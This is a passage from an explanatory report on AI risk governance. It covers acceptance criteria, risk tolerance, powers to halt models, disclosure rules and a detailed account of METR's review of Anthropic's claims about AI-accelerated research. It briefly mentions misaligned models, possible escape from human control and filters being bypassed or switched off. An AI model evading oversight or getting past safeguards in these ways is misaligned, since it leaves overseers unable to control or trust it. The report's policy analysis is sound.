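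A rule based on the best estimate also gives the bank no reason to test thoroughly. If it had tested only 20 people and found one error, its best estimate would still be 5%, but the upper limit would be about 25%. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers make upper-bound estimates of a model's capabilities, so that it does not cross a threshold unnoticed.

The committee should choose its rule before seeing the results, since otherwise it can pick the one that gives the answer it wants. Suppose it chose the cautious rule. The model fails, so the committee postpones the launch and asks for more evidence. The risk team finds 300 more past borrowers from the smaller group who repaid their loans, and the model would have refused 15 of them. That brings the total to 25 errors in 500 cases. The best estimate is still 5%, but the upper limit has fallen to about 7.3%, or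 2.9% after review, so the model passes.

At the upper limit, officers must reverse at least 59% of the wrongful refusals, so the review has to work almost exactly as well as it did in the trial. The review would also be a lot of work, because officers would have to check about 2,190 files a month if the model correctly refused all 2,000 monthly applicants who would not repay.

The gap in the data on past refusals is still open. If it hid a true rate of 10%, 4% would remain after review, which is above the tolerance. The committee therefore approves the launch on the condition that the bank also carries out the experiment of lending to a random sample. The register now has these additional entries:

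| Field | Entry at launch |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | At most 3% wrongful refusals in any group, judged by the upper limit |
| Key risk indicator | Model's wrongful refusal rate; above 3%, officers must review every refusal |
| Key control indicator | Share of wrongful refusals reversed; at least 60% |
| Residual risk | Smaller group: 2.0%, upper limit 2.9% |
| Open gap | Past refusals; the bank will lend to a random sample |
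| Decision | Launch with review; suspend the model if new results put any group above the tolerance |

The control indicator needs a separate test, because officers reviewing a live refusal do not know whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank could mix unmarked files of past borrowers who repaid into the officers' queue and count how many the officers approve.

### Acceptance criteria for general-purpose models

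Developers of general-purpose models face the same choice with much weaker risk estimates. The European Commission published the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models.

A company that signs the chapter defines measurable tiers for each major risk, based at least on the model's capabilities, and includes at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin, because tests may underestimate the model, users may find ways to improve it, and safeguards may work less well than expected.

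Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as strengthening the safeguards or withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess it again. The Code therefore favours the cautious rule, but each company decides how large the margin should be and how much risk is acceptable.

The companies' own frameworks express their criteria in very different ways. They change often, so the table gives the date of each version.

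| Framework | What the company has to establish | Connection to release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model with "High" capability | Required before deployment; at "Critical" capability, also during development |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Both are conditions for deployment |
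| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case is adequate for each critical capability level that the model has reached | Required before general release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report makes the case for going ahead | Executives approve the report; the board and Trust must approve some cases |

xAI's criteria are the easiest to check because they contain numbers, but the numbers describe the model's answers and not the resulting harm. Answering 1 in 20 restricted queries might not matter for a weak model and could be disastrous for a strong one. Users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

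OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their criteria more closely to harm, but words such as "sufficiently" and "adequate" leave a lot to the judgement of the people deciding. Two reviewers could both follow the criteria and still reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also consider what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic may argue that its model adds little to existing risks. But small increases can add up. If ten companies in turn each raised the total risk by 10%, which each could call a small contribution, the total would end up about 2.6 times as high.

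### Who should set the tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other dangerous industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Until AI has comparable rules, the paper recommends that developers state their own tolerance openly, consult the public and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. A developer that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily tell what it is.

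British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The committee thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it identifies in the UK's arrangements is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organisations asked the Senate in September to have the government set binding safety standards instead of leaving this to AI companies.

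Companies know their models better than any legislature does, and they can revise a risk threshold faster. But they profit from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. This conflict of interest is a good reason for public authorities to decide how much risk is tolerable, even if companies supply most of the evidence.

Regulators can check a limit on aircraft failures against engineering data and a long record of flights, but nobody could verify that a new AI model had less than a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe. For now, a government could more realistically name the scenarios it considers intolerable, specify the evidence that developers must provide, and require them to use cautious estimates.

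### Who may stop a system

Inside the bank, the head of consumer lending can suspend the model and the risk committee can withdraw it. An outside authority matters most if they should act but refuse. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. The Act's duties for these systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request safeguards, restrictions or a recall, and it can fine a developer that does not comply.

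The UK has no law of this kind for the most capable models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this arrangement does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, or that anyone acts if the institute disagrees with a company's assessment. The committee lists the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as one of the ten gaps.

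The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI on November 30, according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The first is human control, which includes being able to notice when AI is going wrong and intervene. Burnham presented the principles as a starting point for international talks.

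American lawmakers have made more specific proposals, though none had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would give the government the legal power to block a model but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

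Three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | How the government could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
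| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues, who support the bills, consider that delay far too long. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors describe the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

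Opponents of state power to block models can point to the history of drug regulation. Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove that a new drug works before they sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused. Still, regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product, while people who would have benefited from a blocked one may never know it.

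An approval process also favours large companies, which can handle the paperwork and the wait more easily than smaller competitors. A government could misuse its power, for example by delaying approval of a model from a company that had criticised it. Officials may lack the expertise to judge the models, in which case they would depend on the developer's evidence anyway.

National governments also have limited reach. The British committee notes that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside UK jurisdiction. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to control after release. If the UK blocked such a model, law-abiding British companies might lose access to it while attackers elsewhere kept theirs.

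These objections are stronger against a licence for every release than against an emergency power, because licensing delays harmless models too, while an emergency order affects only a model that officials have reason to think is dangerous. But an order may come too late if the developer has already published the model's weights, so the case for prior approval is strongest for releases that nobody can reverse. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of abuse by requiring officials to give written reasons, setting an expiry date for each order and letting developers appeal to a court.

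## Communicating risk, and whether outsiders can understand and check the account

The bank's committee approved the credit model because the bank would wrongly refuse at most 2.9% of creditworthy applicants in the smaller group. That figure holds only if loan officers keep catching most of the model's mistakes, and it leaves out everyone the bank turned away in the past. Directors, regulators and applicants all need some of this information, but each will receive a different version.

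### Who tells whom

Risk reports usually get shorter as they move up a company. The risk team's memo gives the error rate before and after review, the range, the missing data and the condition about loan officers. The summary for senior managers may keep only the best estimate of 2.0% and the tolerance of 3%, and the directors may see only a green mark on a slide. The slide is accurate, but a director who has seen only the slide could vote to end the review to save money, without knowing that the upper limit would then rise to 7.3%. A summary can drop most of the numbers if it keeps the conditions on which the conclusion depends.

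Information also passes from developers to deployers. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They also explain how to interpret the output and what human oversight the system needs. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, but developers of general-purpose models must already give documentation to companies that build products on those models.

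The contents of a regulatory filing depend on the regulator's job. A banking supervisor wants to know whether a faulty model could cause losses, while a consumer authority wants to know which customers were refused. A company that plans to sell shares to the public also files a prospectus with the securities regulator, including a description of the risks to its business. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the company has a strong reason to keep it accurate.

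Developers inform the public about risk mostly through system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. A risk report can cover several models, including ones that only the company's staff use. Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 sets out the structured arguments described earlier, with the evidence for each claim. It also covers recent changes to the company's thresholds, lists limitations, and includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

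| Document | Main readers | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk summary | Senior managers and directors | The estimate, its range, the conditions it depends on and the decision needed |
| Instructions for use | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, known weaknesses, human oversight and maintenance |
| Regulatory filing | Public authorities or investors | Whatever the law asks for, such as risk assessments or risks to the business |
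| System card | Customers, researchers and the public | One model's abilities, test results and safeguards |
| Risk report | Researchers, regulators and the public | The risks of a company's models, the evidence and the company's conclusions |

Companies sometimes disclose unwelcome facts in these documents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes Anthropic's disclosure in its August report that the filters had been off during these contractor chats over 11 months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of risk reports, wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that the company did not leave out the worst facts without saying so, which readers cannot check.

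### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

A short public statement can do more damage than a long, unread document. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists did not accept. On March 31, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought leading experts to the city for a meeting that lasted about an hour.

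Shortly before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. But seismologists do not regard a series of small tremors as a sign of safety. At the meeting, one of the experts said a major earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

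On April 6 an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many residents traditionally spent the night outdoors after strong tremors, but relatives of some of the dead said the official reassurance had persuaded their families to stay inside. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

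To counter a prediction that had no sound basis, the authorities gave a reassurance that also lacked one. It would have been more accurate to say that a major earthquake was unlikely but much more likely than usual. Suppose, with invented figures, that tremors raise the chance of a major earthquake in a given week from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. There is still a 99.5% chance that none will happen that week, but the danger is a hundred times greater than usual, which may be enough reason for someone in an old stone house to sleep elsewhere.

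Officials have reasons to avoid such warnings. People may ignore a warning if several earlier ones were not followed by a disaster, and leaving home is disruptive. These are reasons to give people the probability of a disaster and some practical advice, so that those in the weakest buildings can choose differently from those in the strongest, but they do not justify telling everyone that the danger has passed.

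### What California and the EU require

Lawmakers have begun to specify what developers of the most capable AI models must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its models against theft and governs the whole process. It must also follow the framework, review it every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

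When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The basic requirements are modest and cover things such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

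The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI relies more on confidential reporting. Companies that sign its safety chapter send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Each report describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. It also includes any reports from independent evaluators.

| | SB 53 (large developers) | EU Code (signatories to the safety chapter) |
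|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Goes to the AI Office within five business days of its approval |
| New model | Public transparency report by release | Model report to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Updates | New report for a substantially modified model | Normally at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | No separate schedule for models that never reach the market |
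| Public access | Framework and transparency reports | Summaries, if they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| Omissions | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security | The AI Office sees the full text unless national security law forbids it; public summaries may omit sensitive material |

The EU's supervisor therefore sees more information than California's, but the public is entitled to more in California. SB 53 also covers internal use more clearly. In the EU, a model that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never require a model report, even if the company's researchers use it every day.

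SB 53 has a useful rule for passages that a company redacts before publication. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so readers at least learn where the gaps are. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years.

### Transparency to understand and transparency to check

In the Munich study, transparency means that both experts and non-experts can understand and use a framework. Transparency can also mean that outsiders can check whether a company's claims are true.

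A framework can give outsiders an account that they can understand but not fully check. Suppose the bank writes to a rejected applicant that a computer model scored the application, that a loan officer reviewed the result, and that the main reason was irregular income. The applicant can understand this and correct a misread payslip, but the letter doesn't show whether the bank treats the smaller group fairly.

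To repeat the bank's calculation, an outsider needs the 500 test cases, the definition of a wrongful refusal and the results of the officers' reviews. Few applicants could use this material, and the files contain other people's financial details. The bank could instead let an independent statistician repeat the calculation on its premises and publish the result. Applicants would then have to trust the statistician, but they would no longer have to rely on the bank alone.

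A risk report's length is a poor guide to whether outsiders can understand or check it. A reader of a 186-page report may find plenty of detail and still be unable to tell which results determined the conclusion. A short summary is more useful if it gives the conclusion, how sure the company is, the assumption most likely to be wrong and a reference to the evidence. Specialists can then check the evidence, and other readers can see what any disagreement is about.

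### Measuring how much companies disclose

The best-known measure of company openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, what it discloses about the model's properties and risks, and how people use the model after release. Some companies submitted the information, and the researchers collected it for the others from public sources.

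The average score was about 41 points. IBM scored highest at 95, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest at 14 each. The developers of the best-known models scored in between, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

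The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since rewritten many indicators, making some stricter, and added companies that scored poorly, such as xAI and Alibaba. The fall in the average therefore does not prove that companies became that much more secretive. A company's rank within one year is better evidence of its transparency than the change in its score from year to year.

The index's results are less favourable than SaferAI's scores for risk disclosure, where nine of 12 companies earned at least 50%. One likely reason is that SaferAI assessed what companies promise in their safety frameworks, while the index counts what they have disclosed. Neither measures whether the information is true. A company could earn a point by publishing a figure that outsiders cannot verify, and a company with a high total could still have an unsafe model.

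### How fast was AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

A dispute over one sentence in Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how much can depend on evidence that stays private. The sentence concerned automated research and development, in which AI systems help build their successors. This could make progress too fast for safety work and outside oversight to keep up, so Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for what it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

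*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other resources. Because expected improvement also counts, the current speed alone cannot determine whether the company has met the threshold.

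#### The public and private versions

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which the non-profit evaluator METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

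METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the estimate had a hypothetical standard error of 0.2 and was as likely to be too high as too low, there would be a 44% chance that the true value was above 2, which "less than two" rules out. Anthropic believed its figure was too high, which would lower that chance, but not to nearly zero.

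The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it was misleading about how sure Anthropic was. Readers would have concluded from it that the company had not reached the factor of two. If they had seen the private version, they would have started to prepare for the possibility that it had.

METR's May 2026 review had criticised how an earlier report, from February, handled evidence on the same subject. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was also too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the risk. METR still agreed, based on later evidence, that the risk was very low, and it recommended that Anthropic publish measures that would give earlier warning of acceleration.

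#### What METR could see and publish

METR published three documents on these questions in the autumn. The October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers another part of the August report, the argument about misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

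The two November documents rested on much more evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to unreleased models.

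According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors go faster.

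METR therefore had a stronger right to disclose redactions in November than in October, yet readers saw less of the important evidence. This is probably because the October reviewers had handled only a report, while the November team had seen the company's research data. The number of redactions is not a good measure of openness unless readers also know how much the evaluator could see.

#### METR's findings

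Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

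METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%, because Anthropic would also have had reason to increase the computing power it uses for experiments. One model that Tadepalli uses is:

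Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In this model, doubling the computing power for research speeds up progress by about 37% even if the researchers get no extra help. How much of a speed-up is due to AI and how much to computing power is partly a matter of definition, since a company may buy more computing power because AI has given it more experiments to run. But the division affects whether Anthropic meets the threshold, which it does not if the acceleration comes from resources other than AI.

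METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it said the models might plausibly have crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

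The published evidence does not settle whether the acceleration met the policy's threshold. METR measured it against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during METR's comparison period, doubling that rate might not meet the threshold. The evidence shows more clearly that the August wording did not convey the company's own uncertainty.

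#### Anthropic's statement in November

Anthropic's public position changed within days. In an amended prospectus in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a second amendment of November 10, in which the company said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

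| Date (2026) | Source | Position on the factor of two or the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public report | Research is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Anthropic, private report | Estimate just below 2; plausibly above it |
| Early November | Anthropic, prospectus | It may imminently meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR, review | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
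| November 9 | Anthropic, system card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic, amended prospectus | The company has met it |

The last two statements can both be true, although they seem contradictory, because, as Zinner points out, the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about the company's expectations for its research as a whole. Still, someone who read only the system card would have had the wrong impression of Anthropic's position a day later.

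News coverage simplified the matter further. The summary of an AP story (2026) stated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks and had a wide range.

### When secrecy is justified

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two main reasons for withholding evidence: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic (2025) gave similar reasons for redactions in an early risk report, and redacted commercially sensitive information only where the public benefit of disclosing it did not justify the loss.

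The case for secrecy is strongest when the information could do harm. A list of questions that get past a model's bioweapon filters would help attackers more than other readers. A developer can instead publish the failure rate and show the examples to a few trusted experts.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that its research data could accelerate other developers, which is partly a safety concern because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, so outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR believes readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

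The most important missing material may be METR's reasons for its conclusions about the future. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might well show competitors where to invest, but a government would also need it to judge how much time it has.

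Neither argument applies to the sentence in the August report. Writing "about two" instead of "less than two" would hardly help competitors go faster, because they learn how to do that from the methods behind a result. Anthropic later let METR publish the figure of 1.97. It could have given its estimate and its doubts in August and still kept the data private.

Giving evaluators more access also creates risks, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In its list of updates, METR describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies can limit the danger by keeping the data on site and bringing the evaluators to it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes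 such an arrangement, in which METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

This arrangement protects secrets better than it protects the evaluator's independence. Anthropic believes evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but it chose the evaluator, controls its access and keeps some power to redact. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is good evidence that it resisted this pressure, but other evaluators might not.

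### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, proposes how to turn company disclosures into a system of public oversight. It starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and requires them to disclose it. Public authorities then verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The Carnegie writers advise on practical choices, such as which companies to include, how detailed the published frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

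This is a sensible division of labour while nobody knows which safeguards work best. A law passed in 2025 that prescribed particular tests would probably already be out of date. Disclosure also lets outsiders see when a company breaks its promises, and the threat of a fine gives the company a reason to keep them.

So far, however, the system relies more on trust than on verification. SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Companies send their own quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which has traditionally handled disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The Carnegie analysis acknowledges that California needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents, and has yet to address AI systems that fully automate AI research.

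Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have enough to verify, because companies rarely make standardised claims and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that many researchers can debate it and work out standards.

The Anthropic dispute supports part of this objection. A factor of two is an unusually precise claim, and METR had more access than almost any outsider, yet reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR could establish with far more confidence that Anthropic was less open about uncertainty in its public wording than in its private wording. Verifiers can therefore already usefully check whether a company has reported its own evidence fairly, even where nobody can yet say whether its conclusion is right.

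Slow reporting is also a problem. About three months passed between the August report and the statement that Anthropic had met the threshold. At twice the old rate of progress, three months bring as much change as six did before, so quarterly summaries may describe models that the company has already replaced. A better rule would require a developer to notify the state within days of concluding that it has crossed, or plausibly crossed, a threshold.

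The state also needs a routine right to see what a company has redacted. SB 53 makes companies keep the original text, but that is only useful if someone eventually reads it. The EU's AI Office already receives full model reports from the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence. A subpoena could work once, but a permanent right of inspection would be fairer because it would apply equally to companies that never invited an evaluator in.

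Officials with that right would need technical staff and strong security, and they could leak or misuse what they learn. California could reduce these dangers by letting a few officials or certified evaluators inspect the most sensitive data at the company, as METR did. The state would choose the evaluators.

The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the outcome. These moves do not refute the report's proposal, but they show how few experts there are. A state that wants independent verification will have to train some experts of its own or pay enough to keep them.

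## Balance: general rules and specialised additions

The rules used to check an AI system can be general or specialised. A general rule such as "manage harmful bias" applies to a bank's credit model, a hospital's diagnostic software and a chatbot, but the people responsible for each still have to work out what to measure. A specialised rule can specify the measurement, the data and the deadline, but it covers only one use. Every new use needs another rule, and a company that works in several fields has to follow overlapping rules.

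Hohma and colleagues' remedy, drawn from the Munich workshops, is a common base with additions for each sector. It leaves open who should write the additions and how many a company can handle. Several major frameworks already use this design, and their experience offers some answers.

### The NIST framework and its profiles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and independent of any sector or use. Its core consists of four functions, which the invented bank would carry out as follows:

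- **Govern.** The bank sets its policies and roles, including who owns the risk of unequal refusals.
- **Map.** Staff describe what the credit model is for, who uses it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure.** The risk team tests the model and finds error rates of 2% and 5% in the two groups.
- **Manage.** The risk committee decides on a response, such as having loan officers review refusals, and staff carry it out.

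The Govern function covers the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories beneath the four functions. They describe outcomes and mostly leave the method to the user, though NIST also publishes a playbook of suggestions.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector, technology or use. NIST calls its generative AI profile "cross-sectoral", because the same chatbot might serve a law firm or a hospital. NIST published the profile in July 2024. It lists 12 risk areas, including false output and leaks of private data, and suggests more than 200 actions linked to the four functions.

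An addition meant to make a general framework more practical can become too long to use, especially for a small company. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, objected that the draft labelled several hundred actions as "foundational", which left users without a short list to start from. They suggested marking a core set and sorting the actions by how experienced an organisation is and whether the necessary technology is ready. Some actions assumed an internal audit team, which many developers lacked, or methods for tracing AI-generated content that still needed work.

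NIST's next profile is for critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and transportation. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out what it should add. Operators of such systems often need predictable behaviour, equipment that fails safely, and AI that can work with old machinery spread over many sites. For example, an AI system that balances a power grid should lose performance gradually when conditions worsen and alert its human supervisors. The profile is also meant to help operators explain their needs to suppliers, and to reconcile terms that AI developers and engineers use differently.

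The concept note contains no detailed instructions yet. NIST is asking operators and suppliers which existing guidance confuses or contradicts them, which is a sensible place to start. It has also released a preliminary draft of a separate profile on AI and cybersecurity. An electricity company that used a generative AI agent to respond to cyberattacks could eventually have to consult the base framework and three profiles. Unless NIST says which document takes priority, the company will have to resolve any overlaps itself.

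### The ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also builds its AI risk guidance on general guidance. ISO 31000 gives a common vocabulary and process for managing any kind of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that process to AI and, as *CENTRY* (2026) notes, places it within an organisation's existing risk management.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation plans, carries out, checks and improves its work on AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* counts 38 controls in the standard, under nine objectives. An accredited body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year.

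The standard has the same basic structure as ISO's standards for information security and quality, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its procedures to AI. But the certificate covers the organisation's processes, not a particular product. The bank could hold one even if its credit model wrongly refused 5% of creditworthy people in the smaller group, as long as the bank followed its procedures for finding and treating such problems.

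### The layers of the EU AI Act

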